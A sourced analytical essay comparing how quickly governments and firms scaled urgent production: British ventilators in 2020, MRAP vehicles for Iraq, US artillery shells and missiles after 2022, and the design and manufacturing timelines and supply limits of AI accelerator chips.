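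Despite the shortfall, health officials knew of no patient who needed a ventilator and could not get one, but this was partly luck. On 24 March, planners thought England might need 17,500 ventilator beds by 13 April, and Britain as a whole had only about 10,900 machines on that date. Advisers believed at the time that demand was doubling every three days. At that rate, demand would grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), so even Penlon's 28 days would have been far too slow.

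Changes in behaviour could reduce the need for ventilators much faster than factories could increase the supply. In a model from 17 March, the worst case required 138,000 ventilator beds, but the number could fall to between 2,400 and 11,300 if three-quarters of people complied with social distancing. Doctors also found other ways to treat severe cases, and some preferred to keep patients on non-invasive breathing support for longer. By 8 April the planning estimate was down to 6,200 beds, fewer than the number of ventilators England had owned before the pandemic.

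The government had already signed most of its purchase contracts by then. On 15 April it set new targets of 18,000 ventilators by the end of April and 30,000 by the end of June, to prepare for a second wave. It missed both targets. In May it cut Penlon's order from 15,000 to a maximum of 12,696. By mid-September hospitals had received only about 2,150 of the machines bought or built through the two programmes, and most of the others were in warehouses.

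The late ventilators still had some value as insurance, because another wave was possible and stored machines remain usable. The government later described the equipment as a strategic reserve. The insurance argument is much weaker for a device like VITAL, which was built to last a few months.

*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the Covid inquiry's report on procurement, puts total British spending on ventilators at about £700 million and counts the use of domestic manufacturers among the government's most successful efforts. The programme succeeded in building a reserve but came too late for the first wave, and even the best adapted design could not have changed that without an earlier start.

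## Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and artillery shells for Ukraine

Britain ordered Penlon's ventilator two weeks after recognising that it was short of ventilators. The US military took 21 months to order mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq after recognising the need for them, although the first manufacturer then began delivering within three months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials signed the first contracts for replacement weapons within months, but four years later the United States was making little more than a third as many 155 mm artillery shells as planned.

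### Twenty-one months to decide

The Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, is an armoured truck whose raised, V-shaped hull protects the crew from a bomb underneath better than a flat floor does. Roadside bombs were causing about 75 per cent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008).

Marine Corps commanders asked for 1,169 armoured vehicles in February 2005, and some had described similar needs as early as January 2004. The Marine Corps decided to meet the request with armoured versions of the Humvee, the military's standard light vehicle, but commanders kept asking for something stronger for the next 18 months. In November 2006 it signed a contract with a single supplier and ordered the first 144 vehicles (280 by GAO's earlier count).

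*Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, gives the main dates. "Initial capability" means the point at which the first military units can use new equipment in operations.

| Clock starts at | Months to first deliveries (February 2007) | Months to initial capability (October 2007) | Months to 9,121 delivered (May 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need stated, February 2005 | 24 | 32 | 39 |
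| First contract, November 2006 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Production approved, February 2007 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

The decision took seven times as long as the first delivery. If the Marine Corps had signed its first contract three months after the request, and delivery had still taken three months, the first vehicles would have arrived in August 2005, 18 months sooner. Faster production could have saved at most three months. The 18-month estimate is a little high because it assumes that the manufacturer was as ready in 2005 as it was in late 2006.

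Officials spent much of the 21 months adding armour to Humvees, which was a reasonable first response but the wrong remedy. Insurgents countered with larger bombs and with explosively formed penetrators, which can pierce heavy armour. The danger was obvious throughout, but officials still did not decide quickly, probably because they thought they already had a solution.

This kind of decision delay, the time between the need date and the go-ahead, can be a large part of a programme's total time, but it is easy to leave out of the history because no one is designing or building the product yet. The B-29 programme waited 25 months between the War Department's refusal of funds and the first contracts, while the comparable delay for COVID-19 vaccines was less than three months.

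### Nine thousand vehicles in 15 months

The Marine Corps asked companies for vehicles that already existed or needed only minor changes. It kept its requirements to a minimum and gave priority to protecting the crew. Sullivan considers this the biggest difference between the MRAP and a normal weapons programme, because almost nothing had to be invented.

No single company could build enough mine-resistant vehicles, so the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine. Each contract allowed for up to 4,100 vehicles a year, but the government promised to buy only four from each company, for testing. One company could not deliver its test vehicles in time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so both lost their contracts. Five companies eventually received nearly all the orders. Four of the five had long experience building military or commercial vehicles in large numbers.

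Rival designs were more useful in the MRAP programme than in the British ventilator programme, where most produced nothing that hospitals could use. The military wanted all the acceptable MRAPs it could get, so having several designs increased output as well as protecting against failure.

The programme relied heavily on concurrency, buying vehicles while still testing them. Tests ran from March 2007 to June 2008. Engineers first looked for vehicles that protected crews well enough to be sent to Iraq. Later phases used more powerful explosives and longer drives, up to 12,000 miles per vehicle. In operational testing, troops use equipment in realistic conditions. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before this testing began and thousands more before it ended.

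Very little of this production went to waste. The military accepted 110 vehicles from two companies and then found them unfit for the job, but these were less than 1 per cent of the 14,173 it had ordered by mid-2008.

In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority and approved a DX rating, which put its contracts ahead of nearly all others. Officials expected armour steel and tyres to run short, so they paid to expand production of both. The Secretary of the Army waived a rule that armour plate must come from American or Canadian mills. Managers at four of the manufacturers told GAO that their companies had spent a lot of their own money on steel, components and factory space before orders arrived.

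Deliveries then rose quickly and stayed fairly close to the plan.

| Month | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 74 | 64 |
| July 2007 | 154 | 161 |
| September 2007 | 269 | 314 |
| November 2007 | 929 | 842 |
| December 2007 | 1,076 | 1,189 |
| February 2008 | 1,293 | 1,428 |

By the end of October 2007, the companies had delivered about 1,320 vehicles. Commanders had originally requested 1,169, so by that standard October is a fair date for when the companies had delivered a useful quantity. By then the military wanted far more, and by mid-2008 the approved requirement was 15,838. Manufacturers had built 16,204 by July 2009. Congress had provided about $22.7 billion, or roughly $1.4 million per vehicle.

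### Fitting the radios

The manufacturers delivered MRAPs without radios, navigation equipment or devices for defeating roadside bombs. A navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, installed these afterwards, so the manufacturers did not have to deal with equipment that differed between the army, the marines and the other services.

Equipping the vehicles was slow at first. The first ten waited an average of almost 14 days at Charleston and then took another 14 to equip, so they were not fit for use until about April 2007. Engineers had to work out 27 main layouts and check that the devices did not interfere with each other. In one company's vehicles, workers had to take out a rack, turn it 90 degrees and put it back before the radios would fit.

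Queues delayed vehicles more than installing the equipment did. Many contracts called for delivery at the end of the month, so vehicles arrived in large batches. Officials therefore asked the five main manufacturers to deliver every week. In the first week of March 2008 the centre processed 276 vehicles, taking an average of less than ten days each, including less than two to install the equipment.

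The centre kept pace with production, but getting vehicles to the troops still took time. According to GAO's 2008 report, 9,121 vehicles had been delivered but only about 6,600 had been fielded.

### Faults and upkeep

Automotive tests found shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. Military evaluators judged that all the MRAPs protected their crews adequately, but listed limitations such as size, weight, poor visibility and restricted loads. A survey of more than 300 soldiers found that they were satisfied with the MRAP overall. They thought the vehicles suited supply convoys and route clearance, but not patrols in narrow streets or long off-road journeys. By October 2009 the Pentagon was buying an all-terrain version for Afghanistan.

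Buying from five companies also made maintenance harder. The vehicles had few parts in common with one another or with the rest of the military's fleet, and mechanics needed separate training for each type. The military had originally planned for a small, short-lived fleet maintained by contractors, with one company representative for every ten vehicles. That became impractical as orders grew and the expected service life rose to 15 years. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) describes this as putting short-term speed ahead of long-term upkeep.

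The military could accept these faults because they mostly limited where the vehicles could go and how much they cost to run. A serious fault in the armour would have been much worse, so it made sense to test protection first and the rest later.

### Which lessons transfer

Sullivan told Congress that four of the programme's practices could work elsewhere: using only proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum, making suppliers compete, and leaving the final fitting-out to the government. Two other advantages could not be copied widely. One was the DX rating, since not every programme can have the highest priority. The other was nearly unlimited money, mostly from emergency budgets outside the normal process.

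It is hard to know how much speed the four practices would produce without priority and money. Companies may have bought steel early because they expected the government to keep ordering, and GAO did not compare the MRAP with a similar programme that lacked both. The four practices have not made ordinary weapons programmes fast. In 2026 GAO reported that major programmes were expected to take more than 12 years to deliver an initial capability. Most of those programmes, however, are more complicated than an armoured truck.

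### Shell production against its targets

A 155 mm round is the standard ammunition for American heavy howitzers. One factory forges and machines the hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive. Other plants make the fuze, which sets off the explosive, and the propelling charge, which launches the shell from the gun. A gun crew needs all of these parts, so in simplified form:

*complete rounds per month = the smallest of (bodies, filled shells, propelling charges, fuzes)*

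If factories can make 40,000 shell bodies a month and 100,000 of every other component, the army gets 40,000 rounds a month. Extra money for fuzes or explosives would not increase output until factories made more shell bodies.

American factories were making about 14,000 artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine, just enough for normal training. The U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, which probably dates from late 2023, set targets of 60,000 a month by the following summer and 100,000 by the end of 2025. A Pentagon industrial plan moved the second deadline up to October 2025. In July 2025 the Army postponed it to the spring of 2026, according to Minadeo (2025) in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*.

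| Date | Rounds per month | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | None yet |
| 2024 | 30,000, then 40,000 | 60,000 by summer 2024 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by October 2025 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |

The last figure comes from the Pentagon's inspector general and appears in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). It is lower than the Army's figure for the previous July, so either production fell or the two offices counted differently.

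The first doubling was fairly quick because the Army could increase output at existing plants. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army commits to increasing artillery production to 100,000 shells per month* lists extra shifts among the early measures. Much larger increases required new factories, and output has hardly grown since late 2024.

The need for 155 mm shells is also very large. The United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million of them, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing 3 million would take about seven years at 36,000 a month, or two and a half years at 100,000 a month, even if no shells were used in the meantime. If 100,000 a month is the useful quantity, the programme had not reached it 49 months after the invasion.

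### Shell bodies

The inspector general found that a shortage of shell bodies was limiting 155-mm shell production, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Four plants were supposed to supply them.

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
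| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The output of the two Pennsylvania plants adds up to exactly 36,000, so the official total apparently leaves out the Canadian shell bodies. Even with those, the four plants were making less than half what the Army had planned.

The Scranton plant was in the middle of a $120 million modernisation but had trouble upgrading its equipment. Fox Business' *US defense industry scrambles to boost artillery production to aid Ukraine* reports that the plant's buildings are on the National Register of Historic Places, which restricts how the Army can alter them.

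Mesquite was a much bigger failure. In November 2022 the Army ordered the new plant from General Dynamics, which had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years. The company proposed to buy equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it for the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials knew the production process was unproven, but accepted it because the equipment was available and they expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines.

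The plant, which cost the Army $469 million, opened in May 2024. By March 2026 it had not made a single body that met the specifications. In June 2025 the Army threatened to end the contract, and in August it stopped work. General Dynamics later agreed to invest more of its own money. According to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites, the amount is $200 million and the company will replace the machinery supplied by its Turkish partner, Repkon.

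Both the MRAP program and the Mesquite plant started with existing equipment. The Marine Corps had asked for vehicles that already worked, but nobody had shown that the machines at Mesquite could make the required shell. The Army also depended heavily on General Dynamics, which ran all three American plants and was due to make about 85 per cent of the planned shell bodies. Officials at Scranton told the inspector general they were concerned about the lack of competition. The Army's contracting office replied that no one had raised this concern with it and that senior officials had approved the plan.

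The Army now expects 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If the other three plants also reach their goals, the total would be 100,000 a month, the original target. The earliest plausible date for meeting that target is therefore December 2028, almost seven years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The inspector general was sceptical even of this date, because the Army had not explained how Mesquite would reach 20,000 a month.

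Work on filling shells is further ahead. General Dynamics has opened a plant in Arkansas that will fill 50,000 shells a month at full capacity, according to Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*. With another new plant in Kansas and improvements in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027. Much of that capacity would be idle, since the four plants that make shell bodies would supply at most 91,000 a month.

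### Explosives, propellant and machine tools

The United States has not made TNT since 1986. Defense One (2025) reports that the Army had been buying it from Ukraine and Russia, neither of which could supply it after the invasion. The Army found new suppliers in South America, Australia and Asia, and secured money for American plants.

Propellant was another bottleneck. Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025) that propelling charges had quickly become the limiting factor. The newer type of charge needs a grade of nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of gun propellant, that no American plant could make, so the Army imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada.

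The Army worked around this problem by bringing back an older charge, the M119, and opening plants in Illinois and Florida to make more charges. The M119 uses a different grade of nitrocellulose, so the Army no longer had to get all its charges from the same scarce supply. The builders of the Liberty ship had chosen an old steam engine for much the same reason.

Long waits for machine tools slowed the new factories. Reim explained that the Army had to import essential equipment from a few specialised manufacturers with long waiting lists. New plants then had to pass safety and performance tests before starting full production. The Ingersoll plant opened in the autumn of 2024 and was still working up to mass production a year later.

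The construction programme also started late. Congress had provided $5.5 billion over three years, but as of October 2025 the money was still moving through contracts. In August 2025, three and a half years after the invasion, the Army signed a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa. Chambers (2025) reports in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* that the contractor had not yet designed the complex.

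### Orders before the invasion

Production of the PAC-3 MSE, one of the most advanced American missiles, more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, even though missiles are more complicated than shells. The Patriot air defence system fires this interceptor at aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compared it with three other missiles that the United States gave to Ukraine.

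| Missile | Orders before the invasion | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, anti-aircraft | No American orders for 18 years | Had to restart |
| Javelin, anti-tank | Production line barely active | Up 14 per cent |
| GMLRS, guided rocket | More than 26,000 in 2017–21 | Up 40 per cent |
| PAC-3 MSE, interceptor | More than 1,000 in 2015–21 | Up more than 100 per cent |

In all four cases the government moved quickly once the war began. For example, it ordered new Stinger missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022. But parts of the missile's seeker, which guides it to the target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. In 2022 the manufacturer hoped to resume production in 2023, but later estimates put the first deliveries no earlier than mid-2026, four years after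 the order.

The PAC-3's manufacturer, by contrast, had begun expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before the war, it planned to make 500 missiles a year. Regular orders had also helped managers find parts that were going out of production and replace them in time.

Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, rather than money spent during it, explain why some missiles did better than others. He studied only four missiles, which he did not choose at random, and the government spent much more wartime money on the PAC-3 than on expanding Javelin production. Still, his conclusion is convincing for the early increase, because a factory expansion that began in 2019 cannot have been a response to an invasion in 2022.

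### Interceptors to 2030

The next increase in PAC-3 production will take years. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise capacity from about 600 missiles a year to 2,000. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 2030 as the date for reaching the new rate and 25 to 51 months as the manufacturing lead time for such missiles.

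Turning the agreement into contracts took most of 2026. The Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin up to $58.6 billion, most of it in July. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, won a $4.7 billion deal in September (Giangreco, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, 2026). Boeing's contract for seekers, worth about $14.7 billion, followed by early October (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*, 2026), about nine months after the original announcement.

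Funding for fiscal 2027 was also uncertain when CSIS published its analysis. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 interceptors, compared with 341 the year before, but 92 per cent of them depended on a separate budget bill that Congress might not pass. Temporary budgets also restrict increases in production, and the Pentagon has avoided them in only 12 of the past 49 fiscal years, according to GAO.

In November 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon also lacked an overarching plan connecting munitions production and funding to what the military needed (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

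### Why vehicles came faster

Part of the difference depends on the starting date used. The military had 9,121 MRAPs 39 months after the need date, while shell production was at 36,000 a month 49 months after its need date. Measuring from the need date makes MRAP manufacturing look slower than it was, because 21 of the 39 months passed before officials signed a contract. After the order, monthly MRAP deliveries grew more than eighteenfold between May and December 2007, while shell production grew about two and a half times in four years.

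The main reason is probably that MRAP production could draw on an existing industry. Companies that already made trucks could switch to armoured ones, and civilian customers had kept suppliers of steel and tyres in business. Shell bodies, military explosives and missile motors have few civilian buyers, so there was little spare capacity to take over.

The military could also use several kinds of MRAP, and when two suppliers failed, the others made up the shortfall. A truck factory could not simply replace the missing output of a plant like Mesquite. Missile makers depend even more on particular suppliers. Loidolt cites a study of 35 munitions in which 98 per cent of the critical components made further down the supply chain had only one source. A priority rating may put one missile ahead of another in such a chain, but it doesn't create a second supplier.

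Companies' incentives also differed. MRAP manufacturers spent their own money because the Pentagon clearly wanted as many vehicles as they could build quickly. Munitions makers are reluctant to build capacity that may go unused, because they have seen orders rise in wars and collapse afterwards. Defense Daily reports that operators at four of the Army's five government-owned ammunition plants told GAO they could not earn back an investment before their contracts ended. JINSA (2026), an advocacy institute that favours a larger arsenal, argues that more orders alone will not overcome shortages of workers, suppliers and factory space.

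In a 1982 mobilisation exercise called Proud Saber, the Pentagon concluded that a six-month surge would produce only a "negligible increase" in output. It blamed slow-to-make components, shortages of specialised equipment and dependence on single suppliers, all of which caused problems again after 2022.

The Pentagon is now trying something closer to the MRAP approach by buying simpler missiles from newer companies. CSIS reports that the Pentagon signed agreements for cheap ground-launched cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 from one manufacturer, Anduril, in 2027. By comparison, budget documents allow 34 months from contract to first delivery for the Tomahawk, a more capable cruise missile. The cheaper missiles have not yet arrived in quantity, so it is too early to know whether the simpler design will save as much time as planned.

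## How fast AI chips are designed and produced

AI chip companies already work with great urgency for commercial reasons. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Unlike makers of artillery shells, chip designers have more demand than they can meet. Their record is a good guide to how far money and competition can shorten schedules before governments intervene.

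### From architecture to installation

An accelerator starts with an architecture, the plan for its computing units, its memory and the routes data will take between them. Logic designers then write a detailed description of the circuits in a specialised language. Verification engineers run simulations to find errors in this description, usually while the designers are still working on it. Physical designers turn the logic into a layout of transistors and wires. Tape-out is the release of the finished layout to the factory.

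The factory makes a set of masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them to print the layers one after another on a silicon wafer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer usually spends three to five months in the factory. Managers can send a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, but these wafers must still go through every step.

Packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. During bring-up, engineers switch on the first samples, look for faults and get software running. Qualification includes tests that extra spending cannot shorten, such as a standard ageing test that runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

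| Step | What mainly sets the pace | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineering | Several months |
| Logic design | Engineering | Several months |
| Verification | Engineering and computing power | Several months, overlapping with logic design |
| Physical design, ending in tape-out | Engineering | Several months |
| Wafer processing | Physical processing | Three to five months |
| Packaging with memory | Physical processing | One to two months |
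| Bring-up | Engineering | Weeks to months |
| Qualification | Engineering and fixed test times | Months |
| Ramp | Factory capacity | Months to more than a year |
| Installation | Buildings and electricity | Weeks if a data centre is ready |

Estimates of the total development time differ. According to Tom's Hardware, designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading accelerator, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the normal time at two to three years. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months from logic design to bring-up, which excludes the earlier architecture work and the later qualification.

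After tape-out, a chip for cars typically needs another 12 to 18 months to reach volume production, according to Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026). Adding 18 to 24 months of design gives a total of two and a half to three and a half years. Data-centre chips may need less time after tape-out because they don't have to meet the same standards as car chips.

### Google's first TPU

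Google deployed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator for running neural networks, much faster than that. In 2013, the company realised that growing use of neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres. Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, confirm the often-repeated figure of 15 months to design, verify, build and deploy the chip. Both worked for Google. They do not give the month when the 15 months began, so the time from recognising the need to deploying the chip may have been longer.

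Bring-up took little of this time. Norm Jouppi, the project's technical leader, wrote that Google had the chip in production use within 22 days of its first tested silicon (The Register, 2016).

The chip was simple by today's standards. It did only inference (running a finished model), and its control circuits took up less than 2 per cent of its area. It was about half the size of the processors Google compared it with and drew 40 watts. Google used an already well-established 28-nanometre manufacturing process and mounted the chip on a card that fitted into a hard-disk slot in its existing servers, so installation didn't have to wait for new ones.

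Google was also lucky. Jouppi recalled that the company shipped the first silicon "with no bug fixes or mask changes", although it was still hiring the team while it built the chip. A fault that required a complete new set of wafers would have added at least three to five months to the 15-month project.

### OpenAI's nine-month chip

Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom, has the shortest publicly documented design time of any advanced accelerator in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. In the summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the chip went from design "to production" in that time, but production had not started, and OpenAI had engineering samples running in a laboratory.

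*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a longer timeline. It dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months, which would place tape-out in late 2025. This is compatible with the nine-month figure if OpenAI first spent about seven months building a team and deciding what it wanted.

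OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported in August that production qualification was still under way and that the company planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. The table uses that planned deployment date and a tape-out date estimated from SemiAnalysis's figures.

| Clock starts at | Months to tape-out | Months to first deployment (planned for December 2026) |
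|---|---|---|
| Design work and hiring, mid-2024 | 16 | About 30 |
| Initial design, early 2025 | 9 | About 23 |
| Tape-out, late 2025 | 0 | About 14 |

Even if OpenAI meets its plan, the steps after tape-out will therefore have taken longer than the nine months of design, and about as long as Electrek's estimate for a normal chip. The companies saved a lot of time on engineering but apparently little or none on manufacturing, testing and preparing for deployment.

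Producing a useful quantity of the chips will take longer. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports talks about installing about 300 megawatts of them in a leased data centre. At the chip's rated 700 watts, that is enough power for at most 430,000 or so chips, and fewer in practice because servers and cooling also use power.

### Frequent releases and late ones

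Meta releases chips faster than OpenAI, but this does not mean that it designs each one faster. Meta (2026) says it can launch a new accelerator every six months or less, compared with every one to two years for the industry. But Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) notes that hardware often reaches production two years after engineers choose the workloads to design it for. If that is also true of Meta's own chips, then about four generations must be in progress at any time:

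*chips in progress = chips released per year × years per chip = 2 × 2 = 4*

In March 2026, Meta had four AI chips in progress or newly finished. One was in production, another had completed laboratory tests, and two were due for mass deployment in 2027.

The company keeps up this pace by reusing parts. It builds each accelerator from chiplets, which are small pieces of silicon that engineers can upgrade separately. Its three newest designs also fit the same racks and network equipment. This approach would help meet an urgent new requirement if engineers had to change only one chiplet. Even then, the change would come too late for any generation whose design was already finished.

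Tesla's AI5 chip shows that a rich company in a hurry can still be late. In June 2024, chief executive Elon Musk promised that the chip would be in cars in the second half of 2025. In July 2025 he said the design was finished, but in January 2026 he said it was almost done, and Tesla taped it out on 15 April 2026. The company expects volume production in mid-2027, three years after Musk's promise. A few early units are of little use, because Tesla needs several hundred thousand finished AI5 boards before it can switch its car production lines to the new chip.

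Tesla's next chip, AI6, has already slipped by about six months because too few of the chips made with Samsung's newest process work. Electrek puts mass production in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Musk was aiming for tape-out in December 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's AI Hardware Push*. He has also suggested a nine-month design cycle for later chips, which Electrek calls unheard of for a major new architecture. Jalapeño makes that goal look less far-fetched, but companies publicise their fastest projects, so AI5's timeline may be closer to typical.

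### The Blackwell respin

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI accelerators, unveiled its Blackwell generation in March 2024. Its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, then found a flaw late in the process. The flaw lowered the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work). According to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*, it was in the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

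Nvidia changed a mask and had the chip remade. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in August that the change was meant to improve yield (The Next Platform, 2024). Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes (Quartz). In October, Huang said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Reuters).

The length of the delay depends on which plan it is measured against. Huang had said that Blackwell would start shipping in Nvidia's second financial quarter, which ended in July 2024. The company sent samples to customers by then, but scheduled the production ramp for the fourth quarter, which began in late October. By that measure, production shipments slipped by up to two quarters. CRN's *Nvidia* cites press reports from August of a delay of three months or more. But Fortune (2024) pointed out that the new date still fell within the second half of 2024,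 as Nvidia had earlier announced, though near the end.

The best estimate is probably about three months, because it matches the press reports and is roughly how long a factory needs to process new wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'* reported in October that the corrected version was about to enter mass production, about two months after Kress announced the change.

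This was a mild fault, since the chips that came out right worked as designed. A logic error would have taken longer to fix, because engineers would have had to correct the design and verify it again before sending it back to the factory. Nvidia could also still sell its previous generation, Hopper, and expected Hopper shipments to rise during the delay. A government waiting for the first accelerator with a new security feature would have no such substitute.

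Huang explained that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all designed from scratch and ramped into production together. Delays are more likely because the computer needs all seven. If each type had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a respin and the risks were independent, the chance that all seven avoided one would be 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. Vaccine officials, by contrast, had improved their odds by backing several candidates, because they needed only one to succeed.

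### What AI has done to design times

OpenAI partly credits its own models for Jalapeño's nine-month development. When it announced the chip in June, it did not disclose which engineering tasks AI had assisted, as TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* noted. In August it said AI had explored different ways of building the circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. According to OpenAI, AI had also improved the arithmetic circuits, fitting more computing power on the chip without delaying the schedule.

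Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, take the short schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design. They also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very good team. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom saves time by reusing much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

The schedule alone doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, because nobody designed the same chip without AI. A nine-month design saves 9 to 15 months compared with the normal 18 to 24. Counted from the first hiring, the saving is 2 to 8 months. AI's share of either figure is unknown, and so is its effect on verification, because OpenAI has not published separate times for that step.

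OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of one model, AI-written code for the finished chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Within two months, engineers working with AI also got three models running well that had not been in the original production plan. These results matter for getting a new chip into use, since customers can do little with an accelerator until their software runs on it, but they don't make tape-out happen sooner.

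*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026) goes much further, predicting that development could fall to a third of its present length, with many projects taking six to nine months. Chen, who designs AI chips at Tenstorrent, reports that teams can now often fix design problems in days that used to take weeks or even a whole quarter. This is one engineer's impression, but Jalapeño's nine months is already at the upper end of the predicted range.

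Faster design has a limited effect on the whole schedule, however. Suppose a chip normally takes 21 months to design and another 15 months from tape-out to volume production, or 36 months in total. Cutting the design time to a third gives:

*7 months of design + 15 months to volume production = 22 months*

That is 39 per cent less than before, a large reduction but well short of two-thirds. To cut the total to 12 months, the company would have to get from tape-out to volume production in five months, and wafer processing and packaging alone usually take four to seven. Chen expects manufacturing limits to become apparent much sooner as design gets faster.

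### Why output cannot jump

A finished chip design still needs factory capacity. The scarcest input limits output, as it does for artillery rounds. For AI accelerators, that input can be processor dies, memory stacks or packaging capacity.

CNAS found in May 2026 that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on expanding AI computing. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. In early 2025 it was running its 3-nanometre lines, which make chips for the newest accelerators, at around 70 per cent of capacity. Since late that year it has run them at or above their planned capacity, partly by postponing maintenance.

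| Part | Supply in 2026 | When it might ease |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 3-nanometre lines full, 2-nanometre lines booked through 2028 | TSMC expects supply to meet demand no earlier than 2027 |
| Memory | Severe shortage, with only three main manufacturers | The head of one, SK Hynix, thinks the shortage could last until 2030 |
| Packaging | Tight but easing after large expansions since 2023 | Already easing, though it reportedly still limits some companies |

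New factories take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC has not started building its fourth factory in Arizona, but customers have already booked all of that factory's capacity. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity even from Nvidia and Broadcom, which are among its largest customers. Analysts also cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million accelerators to three million, reportedly because of limited packaging capacity.

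Making more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the supply of ordinary memory, because each gigabyte of HBM uses as many wafers as three to four gigabytes of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. For years, AI companies could get more chips and memory by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They now have less supply left to take from those buyers, because AI accounts for most of the demand for working memory.

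The shortage began with investment decisions made several years earlier. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers spent less on new plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although demand for AI chips was already surging after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Memory companies were losing money at the time, and earlier booms had ended in overcapacity that bankrupted many of their competitors. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. Munitions companies hesitate to add capacity for much the same reason.

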